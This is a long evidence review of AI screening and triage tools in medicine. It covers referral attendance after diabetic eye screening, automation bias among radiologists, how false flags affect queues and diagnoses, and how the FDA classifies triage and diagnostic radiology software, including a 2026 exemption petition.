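The study can't show whether people completed their referrals, because its data exclude those who didn't attend. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* nevertheless describes patients screened with AI as more likely to see a specialist. But according to the hospital, the researchers found that people who had used the AI tool and attended were 15% more likely to be African American.

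T. Y. Alvin Liu, who led the study, attributes that difference to his belief that an immediate result convinces people they need care. But the clinics with the software may have had more African American patients, in which case the groups would differ even if the software had no effect on attendance. The researchers matched patients on demographic and clinical characteristics, but this may not fully account for differences between clinics.

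The software may also have led to more Black patients being tested. An earlier Johns Hopkins study, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, compared clinics that adopted the software with clinics that didn't. From 2019 to 2021, the share of Black patients who had an annual eye test rose by 12.2 percentage points at the clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others. This is a gain in access, though the photograph taken in the clinic can itself count as the annual test.

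Michael Abramoff, an author of both ACCESS and the 2026 study, is an investor in and director of Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore.

### When the tool flags almost everyone

Attendance also depends on whether the service has the capacity to see the people it invites. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested software that sorts patients' text messages to their care team, using 2,000 past messages from Medicaid patients in three US states. Three physicians judged each message and found that 165 (8.2%) described a hazard, such as a heart problem or a mental health crisis.

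The researchers tried rules, statistical models and large language models, alone and in combination. Their benchmark for working without a physician, based on the IDx-DR pivotal trial, was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and none of these methods reached it. One high-sensitivity screen met their lower standard, which assumes clinicians review every flagged message. It found 85.5% of the hazards but flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages.

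About 70 of those 729 messages, or one in ten, contained a hazard, which is barely higher than the rate among all the messages. If staff had picked 729 messages at random, they would have found about 60 hazards, so the software found around ten more. It also missed 12 hazards in the 271 messages it did not flag. A more sensitive workflow missed only 5 hazards per 1,000 messages, but it sent 878 of those messages to clinicians, so it would save a clinic little reading.

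False alarms delay urgent cases because both wait in the same queue. Suppose a practice receives 1,000 messages a week and its nurses can review 700. The screen flags 729, so the backlog grows by 29 a week. After six months, about 750 messages are waiting. If the nurses read them in order of arrival, a new message about chest pain waits more than a week, even though the software flagged it immediately. Reading the messages with the highest scores first would help if the scores separated urgent messages from harmless ones, but this software's scores separated them poorly.

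In *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa*, an optometrist and an AI program examined retinal photographs of 120 people with diabetes, and 79 (66%) went on to an ophthalmologist's list. The program found more retinopathy and glaucoma than the optometrist, and the optometrist found more disease of the macula, the centre of the retina. If a clinic refers people whenever either the optometrist or the program finds a problem, the extra findings from each make the queue longer, whether or not those findings are correct.

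### Unreadable photographs and the journey to hospital

Many people travel to a specialist because the software couldn't read their photograph. The Thai study in Leigh and colleagues' review used ARDA, retinal software that Google developed, and referred patients whose images were ungradable. The review lists 58.3% of the study's images as ungradable. The share was 29.4% and 35.0% in the two American studies of adults, and zero in ACCESS, whose patients were young.

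A high share of ungradable images undermines the purpose of screening close to home, which is to spare patients unnecessary hospital visits. A patient whose photograph is too dark to grade has to go to the hospital anyway. In Thailand, 89% of the people referred attended, so many of them may have made the journey mainly because their photograph was poor. Others, such as people with cataracts, will have needed the examination regardless.

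Clinics can often prevent ungradable photographs by using eye drops that widen the pupil and let in more light. The Thai clinics photographed people without drops from January to March and with them from April to August. In RAIDERS, staff used drops when a photograph was ungradable and the pupil was narrower than 2.5 millimetres. The drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for some hours, but this is a small inconvenience compared with a day's travel.

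Another solution is for a specialist to review the photographs before the patient is asked to come in for an examination. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement at a hospital in Navarre, in northern Spain. Family doctors there assess the photographs with help from the software and forward any that are suspicious or unreadable to an ophthalmologist. The ophthalmologist reviews them alongside the patient's history and blood sugar measurements and decides whether the patient needs to be seen in person. Patients who don't need to be seen return for new photographs the next year.

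Remote review spares people needless trips but adds another step at which someone can miss the disease. If the ophthalmologist calls in 95% of the ill people, the number diagnosed in the example falls from 49 to 46. Attendance would have to rise from 60% to about 63% to make up for this loss. That seems achievable, because an ophthalmologist's request is more persuasive than a routine letter and the clinic has fewer people to book.

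### The harm of a needless referral

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the tool flagged 3,060 and the confirmatory test found 81 who were ill, so each diagnosis took about 38 visits. If only 60% of the flagged people attend, there are 1,836 visits and 49 diagnoses, which is still about 38 visits per diagnosis. Poor attendance reduces the programme's total cost but does not lower the cost per diagnosis.

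The health service pays for the appointments, but patients pay for transport and lose a day's work. In the Punjab study, 69% of participants had a household income below 30,000 rupees (about $350) a month. A wasted trip to the district hospital is a real loss for such a family and may discourage them from going again.

People also worry while they wait, so a long queue makes every false alarm more harmful. Research on attendance provides little evidence about this harm. Leigh and colleagues' main outcome is whether people attended, so a healthy person who comes because they are terrified of going blind counts as a success. Programmes that use alarming messages could therefore raise attendance and still do more harm than good.

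The physical risk depends on the confirmatory examination. After a retinal screening, the examination usually involves only eye drops and bright lights. After a mammogram or a check of a mole, the patient may have a biopsy, which can cause bleeding, infection or a scar. Some groups of patients can also face more harm than others. In the research that Marso summarises, screening for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, produced more false positives in some groups.

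In diabetic eye care, some false-positive referrals can still be useful because they may bring in people who are overdue for an examination. According to The Ophthalmologist, as few as 20% of Americans with diabetes have the recommended yearly examination. An unnecessary biopsy in a person with no symptoms doesn't have this benefit.

### Getting people to the appointment

Immediate results probably help, as RAIDERS suggests. Software makes them easier to provide because nobody has to wait for a specialist to read the photograph. They work best if the nurse can explain the result and book the appointment before the patient leaves. Education without a personal result seems to do little. The control group in ACCESS was given a scripted explanation of why eye examinations matter, and fewer than a quarter went for one.

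Staff can also schedule some visits by phone after the screening. In the American primary care study in Leigh and colleagues' review, staff called patients within two weeks of the screening, and attendance was 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after a year. In the Thai study, patients received an automatic text message a few days before the appointment. Neither study can show how much the calls or messages contributed, because patients in the AI group got them along with the software.

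Leigh and colleagues call for factorial trials, in which researchers randomly vary several measures at once. For example, half the patients might get their result immediately and the other half later. Within each half, some would get a booked appointment and others would arrange their own. Researchers could then estimate the effect of each measure and whether the measures work better together.

Reminders don't solve practical problems. If a patient can't afford the bus, the clinic would do better to pay the fare or bring an examiner to the village than to send a second text message. Calling people who miss their appointment is a good way to find out what kept them away. The researchers in Punjab did this, trying each participant on three consecutive days before giving up. A clinic could use the same calls to rebook people. If this brought in a third of the non-attenders in the opening example,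 attendance would rise from 60% to 73%, and the programme would diagnose 59 ill people instead of 49.

Someone has to keep a list of the people who are due for an appointment. England's national eye screening programme, which Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* presents as a model, screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, with an uptake of 82.7%. That figure measures attendance at screening, not at visits after a referral, but it suggests what an organised service can achieve. *Factors Associated with Adherence to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that patients at an Australian clinic also said automatic invitations and convenient booking helped them attend screening.

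Newer trials should give better evidence. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* describes a randomised trial, in American clinics for people with poor access to care, that will measure whether patients follow through on referrals. *The Lancet Global Health* published a larger trial from Tanzania in 2026. Its protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, planned for 2,364 participants. Half would receive an AI result and counselling immediately. The other half would receive a phone call after people had graded the photographs, typically two to four weeks later.

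The Tanzanian researchers' main outcome was the share of people who truly have referable retinopathy and attend the eye clinic. This measure is useful because a programme can't raise it by referring more healthy people, even if they all keep their appointments. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, the Tanzanian health ministry has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions.

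### From the examination to treatment

Patients who attend the examination may still not be treated. Leigh and colleagues define uptake as attendance at a follow-up appointment, so their review can't show how many patients went on to have laser treatment or injections, or kept their sight. Liu says researchers still need to find out whether better access to testing improves patients' vision in the long term.

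If 80% of the 49 people diagnosed in the opening example start treatment, the programme treats 39 of the 100 who were ill. Patients may drop out at this stage because treatment is expensive, far away or frightening, or because their eyesight still seems fine. A clinic can find out when patients drop out by recording four dates for everyone the tool flags: the referral, examination, diagnosis and first treatment. Someone should call patients who have no examination date, but if a patient has been diagnosed and has no treatment date, the hospital may have no free appointments.

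## Does a flag help clinicians judge, or does it replace their judgement?

The clinician who examines a flagged patient usually knows about the flag. A referral tool relies on that clinician to form a separate opinion. If the clinician accepts the flag mainly because the software raised it, the software has in effect made the diagnosis, even though it only recommended an examination.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, causes two kinds of error. A clinician may accept a false flag on a shadow they would have called harmless on their own. They may also look less carefully at an unflagged case and miss a tumour they would otherwise have seen. Even diligent clinicians can make these errors. A radiologist who has found nothing in two hundred unflagged scans has a fairly good reason to spend less time on the next one, and will usually be right.

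### What unchecked flags do to the diagnoses

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, everyone the tool flagged (90 ill people and 2,970 healthy ones) took the confirmatory test, and 73% of the diagnoses were right.

Suppose instead that clinicians treat 10% of the flags as diagnoses without testing and send the rest for the test. They wrongly diagnose 297 healthy people. The test gives false positives for another 27 of the remaining 2,673 healthy people, bringing the total to 324 false diagnoses. Clinicians correctly diagnose nine ill people without the test, and the test finds 73 of the other 81, for a total of 82 instead of 81. Only about 20% of the diagnoses are now correct.

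With a for the share of flags accepted unchecked and Sp₂ for the specificity of the confirmatory test, the formula is:

False diagnoses = false flags × (a + (1 − a) × (1 − Sp₂))

| Flags accepted unchecked | False diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | Share of diagnoses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 81 | 73% |
| 1% | 59 | 81 | 58% |
| 5% | 177 | 81 | 32% |
| 10% | 324 | 82 | 20% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 86 | 5% |
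| All | 2,970 | 90 | 2.9% |

If clinicians accept one flag in a hundred without testing the patient, the number of false diagnoses doubles, because the test wrongly diagnoses 1% of healthy people, while accepting flags unchecked wrongly diagnoses every healthy person flagged. This assumes that clinicians pick the unchecked flags at random. They would more likely accept the most convincing flags, which more often belong to people who are ill, so the actual increase should be somewhat smaller.

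Suppose a clinician also sees the unflagged people and, without the tool, would recognise the disease in eight of the ten ill people it missed. If not seeing a flag makes the clinician half as likely to notice the disease, they find four, and the number of ill people that both the tool and the clinician miss rises from two to six.

How much a flag influences the diagnosis depends on the confirmatory examination. When a machine tests sputum for tuberculosis, the X-ray score can't affect the result because the machine doesn't receive it. A flag can much more easily influence an expert who looks again at the same photograph the software has just marked.

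### Experiments with wrong output

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work on computer-aided detection, an older type of software, in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without the software.

In the best-known experiment with AI, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%.

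The effect would probably be smaller in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice, and some of the gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped. The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

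Part of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied nine radiologists using a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on brain scans. Each radiologist read 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. The program had placed a false mark on ten of the scans. The three least experienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for the falsely marked spots in 21 of 30 readings with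 the program and 9 of 30 without it. They recommended catheter angiography, a more invasive test, once with the program and once without it.

The program also helped the same three readers. They found every real aneurysm with it, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. Since every scan had at least one mark, the experiment couldn't show whether readers become careless when a scan has no marks. Several readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the program for high sensitivity and worried little about aneurysms it might miss, which suggests that unmarked scans could make them careless.

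Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology trainees 15 invented breast cases each, some with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and others with one that was too high or too low. The share of early-stage trainees who chose the right management fell from 76% to 48% when the estimate for a benign case was too high, and from 92% to 48% when the estimate for a malignant case was too low. The cases were written descriptions, so the trainees couldn't check the estimate against an image, which may have made it more persuasive than it would be in a reading room.

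The table compares the three experiments by the clinicians' level of experience. The middle column gives results with a correct suggestion, except for the aneurysm experiment, where it gives results without the program.

| Experiment and measure | Readers | Without wrong output | With wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct rating | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
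| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: falsely marked spot rated "certainly not" an aneurysm | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: right management | Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience gave nearly full protection in two of the three experiments and only partial protection in the other. This is a concern for referral-first tools, because developers often build them for family doctors, nurses and outreach workers, who have less practice with the images than radiologists do.

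Some evidence is less worrying. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a clear automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. The 7% figure is close to the 10% assumed in the calculation, but it comes from a different task and doesn't measure how often clinicians skip a confirmatory test.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at correcting AI's mistakes than a colleague's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from AI. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

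Clinicians' own accounts also suggest that they distrust flags. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding inside the skull, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, while half said they trusted it when it agreed. They may be overestimating their independence, since people rarely notice what sways them. But only 12 of the 65 thought false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and radiologists who have dismissed many false alerts may well dismiss a true one.

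### When the experts have already seen the output

Automation bias can also distort the studies that measure a tool's accuracy, if the experts who supply the correct answers know the tool's result.

*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for triaging mouth lesions at screening events in eastern Taiwan. Trained non-specialist staff used handheld devices to photograph the mouths of 602 people, taking about eight pictures of each. The software prompted them to retake blurred or dark pictures, then labelled lesions green (no action), yellow (follow-up) or red (referral to a specialist). Three specialists reviewed all 4,283 usable pictures.

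The software labelled 68 lesions red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them as high risk. They also found four other high-risk lesions, of which the software had labelled one yellow and one green and missed two completely. The red label therefore had a sensitivity of 75%, but with only 16 high-risk lesions the true figure could be between about 51% and 90%.

The specialists first assessed the pictures separately, then met to settle the 112 lesions they disagreed about. Liu and colleagues take the disagreements and the four extra lesions as signs that the specialists did more than approve the software's labels. That seems right, because the specialists would not have disagreed if all three had just copied the labels.

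However, the specialists could see the labels throughout, so a green label may have led all three to pass over a dangerous lesion. The study would then have counted the label as correct. Four such lesions would lower the sensitivity from 75% to 60%. Taking biopsies from everyone might have revealed them, but the researchers considered that neither feasible nor ethical.

One reviewer's opinion can also matter a lot when a label is red. The specialists agreed from the start on 22 of the 68 red labels, and 10 of these were high risk. They initially disagreed on the other 46, of which only two turned out to be high risk after discussion. A clinic with a single reviewer would have no such discussion, and if that reviewer tended to trust red labels, many patients like these 46 would make a needless trip.

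Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem on a much larger scale in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*. They studied Aidoc software that alerts radiologists to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, and that had run at 17 facilities of an American health system for two years. On 30,678 scans for suspected clots, it had a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 99.1%. Aidoc had reported a sensitivity of 94.9% to the FDA, based on 499 cases.

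Sensitivity depended heavily on the clot's location and age. The software flagged 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the fork in the main artery, but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches and 65.3% of those that weren't recent. A companion program, which looks for unsuspected clots on scans done for other reasons, found 336 of 457 (73.5%). Radiologists also find small clots difficult to spot, so they and the software tend to miss the same ones even if neither influences the other.

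Mansuri and colleagues used a language model to extract the correct answers from the radiologists' reports, but the radiologists had seen the software's output. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the software look more accurate than it is, because an alert can draw attention to a clot that the radiologist would have missed. They consider it implausible that a radiologist would decide against reporting a clot because the software's result was negative.

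That is probably true of a clot the radiologist has seen. But a radiologist who trusts the software may not search long enough to find a small one that it missed, and the study would count the scan as a correct negative. Radiologists reported about 430 clots that the software had missed, so they were clearly still looking. If they and the software both missed another 200, the software's real sensitivity was about 82%. The researchers also excluded almost a quarter of the scans because the radiologist's report was uncertain or described the image as inadequate. Those may be the scans where a radiologist relies on the software most.

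### Does moving flagged cases up the queue speed care?

Some triage software only changes the order in which clinicians read cases. A false flag does limited harm there, because a clinician still reads every case and the unflagged ones wait only a little longer. The benefit depends on whether patients were waiting for the reading or for something else.

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and doctors can remove the clot through a catheter if they act quickly. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that detects the blockage on a scan and alerts the stroke team by phone. Four hospitals around Houston started using it on different dates, in an order that was random except that the academic hospital went last. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, helps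 separate the effect of the software from gradual improvements in care.

Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 4 to 18), from a median of 100. The number of patients who could live independently after 90 days did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect the benefit of saving 11 minutes. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than such a small time saving should achieve, and the researchers couldn't explain the drop.

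The software also gave the team the scans on their phones and a shared message thread, so better communication may account for much of the gain. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reported faster treatment with the same software at another hospital. The study was a before-and-after comparison of 222 patients, and one author works for the company that makes the software.

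The LungIMPACT trial in England was far larger and found no benefit for patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that patients had after seeing their family doctor. On randomly chosen days, qXR, the program from the Ugandan tuberculosis study, marked abnormal X-rays for immediate reading.

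| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |

The reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but patients then waited just as long for a CT scan, and the two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that services like these should not use the software to reorder the queue. An earlier study by members of the same team cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. In that study, a radiographer read the X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. In the stroke trial, too, the alert reached a team that could act on it within minutes.

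Readers could see the program's marks on all days, so LungIMPACT tested the order of the queue, not the AI itself. Its data still hint at how readers used the marks. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the program found something abnormal in 503, and readers also reported an abnormality in 450 of those (89%). The program classed the other 55 X-rays as normal, and readers reported an abnormality in only 22 of them (40%). The absence of marks may have reassured readers, or those cancers may have been hard to see. The trial can't separate these explanations because nobody read the X-rays without the program.

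It also shows that rejecting a flag has risks. The median time to diagnosis was 106 days for the 53 patients whose X-ray was flagged as abnormal by the program but was normal in the human report, compared with 38 days when both found it abnormal. However, the researchers know of only a few definite mistakes by readers, and the program also flagged a great many X-rays of people without cancer.

### Keeping the second opinion independent

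The most direct remedy is for clinicians to record an opinion before they see the flag, so that any later change is also on record. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave a reason for each change. Two reasons for changing a rating were about equally common: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The flag helps trainees judge better when they notice a lump they had overlooked, but not when they only feel surer without learning anything new about the image.

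Having clinicians read the scan before they see the software's result takes longer. In the aneurysm experiment, readers took 136 seconds per scan instead of 179 when they looked at the program's marks first, and a clinic that made them read the scan first would probably lose most of that saving. Reading first also works less well when the software sets the order of the queue, because clinicians can guess that the case at the top has a flag. A clinic could mix a few unflagged cases in with the flagged ones, but this would briefly delay the urgent cases.

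Hiding the score is a weaker version of the same idea. An eye specialist who sees a patient after a retinal screening knows that the software flagged something, but doesn't need to know whether the score was 0.45 or 0.95 before examining the eye. The score is still useful, so showing it once the specialist has written down a finding seems a sensible compromise.

Developers can also have a tool abstain, hiding only its uncertain results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports that clinicians received less bad advice this way but missed more disease. This is usually a bad tradeoff for a screening tool. Clinicians may miss more disease because they take a missing result as good news. If so, a clear "could not be assessed" message might help.

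Training and warnings have less support. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing users the system's confidence level, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, found that shaping radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors. Accountability can even push clinicians to act on flags they doubt. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up a doubtful mark for fear of legal trouble.

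Audits of how often clinicians agree with the software can at least reveal when they are accepting flags without testing. In the example of 10,000 people, clinicians who test everyone flagged diagnose 3.6% of those flagged. If they accept 10% of flags unchecked and test the rest, they diagnose 13%. A clinic could spot this increase within weeks if it knew the rate from a period when everyone flagged took the test.

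LungIMPACT included an audit of the 28,261 X-rays on which the program and the human report differed. Experts reviewed 26,505 of them and recommended some action for 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's summary gives 6,750, which seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) An audit like this is a good way to find flags that readers wrongly rejected.

A review of only the X-rays on which the program and the report disagree can't find flags that readers wrongly accepted, because in those cases the two agree. To catch those, a clinician who hasn't seen the program's output would have to reread a sample of the roughly 65,000 X-rays on which the program and the report agreed. The sample would also include X-rays that both had called normal, and 33 of the patients with lung cancer were in that group.

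## How do regulators separate triage software from diagnostic software?

In the United States, software that only moves urgent scans up the queue belongs to a different legal category from software that marks a suspicious spot or estimates whether it is cancer. The category depends on the product's intended use, meaning the purpose the manufacturer gives it. Regulators infer this purpose from the product's labels, claims and design. Two products with almost the same algorithm can therefore face different rules.

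FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet only general rules. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which are testing and labelling requirements that FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review. By law, a new kind of device, however small its risk, is in class III until FDA classifies it. Makers of most class II devices submit a premarket notification (a 510(k)) to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

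Four types of radiology software matter here:

| Type | What the software does | What the testing has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (21 CFR 892.2080) | Alerts clinicians that a scan may be urgent | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review |
| Detection (892.2070) | Directs the reader's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with it |
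| Diagnosis of suspicious lesions (892.2060) | Describes a lesion that somebody has already found | Readers perform better with it |
| Detection with diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds lesions and assesses them | Readers detect and diagnose better with it |

All four types are in class II and need a 510(k), so "triage only" does not lower the risk class of American radiology software, but it does change the evidence the manufacturer has to produce. Detection software for breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay was in class III until 2020. The combined type entered the regulations only in June 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*, although FDA had applied the classification since 2018.

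Leaving the diagnosis to a clinician doesn't distinguish triage software either. The rule for diagnostic software, reproduced in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, also leaves "diagnostic and patient management decisions" to the clinical user. A manufacturer who points out that the doctor decides has described every type in the table. (LumineticsCore, which works without a specialist, belongs to a separate type for retinal software, and FDA's name for that type includes the word "diagnostic".)

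### What triage software may not do

FDA created the triage device type for ContaCT, a stroke program from Viz.ai. Viz.ai applied in September 2017, and FDA granted the application in February 2018. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) added the type to the regulations. The full rule, which FindLaw reproduces, sets three limits.

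The software may not mark or highlight the image, or direct the user to a location in it. The radiologist learns that a scan may be urgent but has to find the reason without the software's help. In the British LungIMPACT trial, however, readers could see the program's marks on the X-ray.

Triage software is also not allowed to remove cases from the reading queue, so it cannot clear cases on its own. A program that discharged the "normal" mammograms in the German screening data would not qualify as triage software, however accurate it was.

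Finally, the software has to run in parallel with the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". If the program crashes or flags nothing, radiologists still read every scan.

These limits restrict the harm an error can do. Suppose 60 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the software moves 12 of them to the front. A patient who was first in line, and whose stroke the software missed, waits an hour longer. The patient may lose some brain function as a result, but a radiologist will still see the scan. FDA's order lists both risks: the software may fail to prioritize a scan that shows disease, and each alert may delay the reading of someone else's scan.

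The order also lists the risk that clinicians will use the alert for a first reading or as an aid to diagnosis, which is outside the intended use. FDA addresses this risk, like every other risk in the order, with testing and labelling. But a radiologist sees the alert before she opens the scan, and a label telling her not to treat it as an opinion about the scan won't make her forget it.

Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA data, lists a triage program for screening mammograms with 89.8% sensitivity and 95.0% specificity. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, the program flags about 55 of every 1,000, of whom five have cancer. A radiologist who treated each alert as a diagnosis would be wrong about nine times in ten, but the same output is quite good for choosing which 55 mammograms to read first.

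### Less evidence for much the same algorithm?

To put triage software on the market, a manufacturer has to give FDA:

- a description of the algorithms, their inputs and outputs, their limitations and their effect on patient care;
- test protocols and datasets, specified in advance, for assessing whether the triage is effective;
- results showing that it is effective, with enough cases from important subgroups (such as different diseases or scanners) to estimate performance in each;
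- test results for the software working alone;
- software documentation, including an analysis of hazards.

The label must describe the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners, and the situations in which the software may fail. It must also report the diagnostic accuracy of the algorithm behind the alerts, with confidence intervals. FDA therefore looks at accuracy, but it does not require a study of how radiologists read scans when they have the software.

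The makers of the other three types have to show that the software improves readers' performance. They usually do this with a multi-reader multi-case study, in which a group of radiologists reads the same set of scans with and without the software. These studies cost a lot because radiologists' time is expensive and each scan needs many readings. For triage software, a company can instead run the software on stored scans and calculate how much sooner the urgent ones would reach a reader. A manufacturer with one good algorithm might therefore bring it to market as triage software first.

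Harrison.ai, an Australian company that argued publicly against the cost of reader studies, has also used the triage route. FDA records show that the agency received the company's application for Annalise Enterprise on 28 November 2025 and cleared it as triage software 95 days later, on 3 March 2026.

The objection to this distinction is that an algorithm can't rank scans by urgency without first estimating which ones show disease. An alert, a box around a lesion and a percentage are different ways to display that estimate. If a box needs a reader study because it may mislead the radiologist, an alert labeled "probably a stroke" may need one too.

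Defenders of the distinction can reply that the evidence required of triage software matches what its makers claim. A triage company claims only that urgent scans get read sooner, so a study of diagnostic accuracy would test something the company hasn't promised. A radiologist still fully reads every scan, including those with cancers the software missed. With diagnostic software, the radiologist may rely on the software's advice to make the diagnosis while reading the scan.

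The reply is convincing about how the software affects the queue, but less convincing about how it affects the reader. The aneurysm experiment by Kim, Schramm and colleagues was essentially a small reader study. It showed that the program's false marks swayed inexperienced readers, which a test of the program alone could not have shown. An alert without a mark is probably less persuasive because it doesn't point the radiologist to a particular shadow, but the triage rule doesn't require anyone to test this.

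Time to review is also a weak measure of benefit. The regulation uses it as an example of effective triage, and the software in LungIMPACT succeeded by that measure, even though patients didn't get their CT scans any sooner. A stricter rule might use time to treatment, or at least time to the next examination, though a manufacturer could fairly object that it doesn't control the hospital's scanners.

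### The petition to end premarket review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt all four types from the 510(k) under certain conditions. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) announced the petition on 29 December. In January 2021, FDA's parent department had already proposed dropping the review for a broad range of such products, but the next administration abandoned the plan, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* describes.

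The new petition, described in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), was narrower. Only a manufacturer with at least one earlier clearance for this kind of software would qualify for an exemption. For triage software, that earlier clearance would have to be for triage software too, because triage software has different special controls. The manufacturer would also have to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the results, and sell only to sites that trained their staff. Users would have to be able to read the images without the software.

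The FDA received more than 45 comments by the 27 February deadline, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Carey reports that most opposed the petition. RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

The College neither endorsed the petition nor rejected it outright, but it passed on its members' concerns. They worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking software from FDA to hospitals, which are not paid for it, and that small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. They also worried that the public would lose the summaries FDA publishes with each clearance, which are currently the main public source on how these products perform.

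The College wrote that if FDA insists that users be qualified to read the images unaided, reader studies may become less relevant, and the makers of detection and diagnostic software could submit tests of the software alone. This proposal runs counter to the usual complaint about triage, because it would remove the difference in evidence by lowering the requirement for diagnosis. Its weakness is that it assumes qualified readers won't be misled by the software's mistakes. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, wrong suggestions from the software misled even the very experienced radiologists.

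FDA refused the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the 16-page response gives these reasons:

- A clearance shows that one device met the standard. It does not show that the manufacturer is proficient in the processes it would need for the next device.
- Under one product code, FDA had put every 510(k) on hold over a period of several years. The reasons in each case included problems with test methods or results, and many of the manufacturers already had an authorization for similar software.
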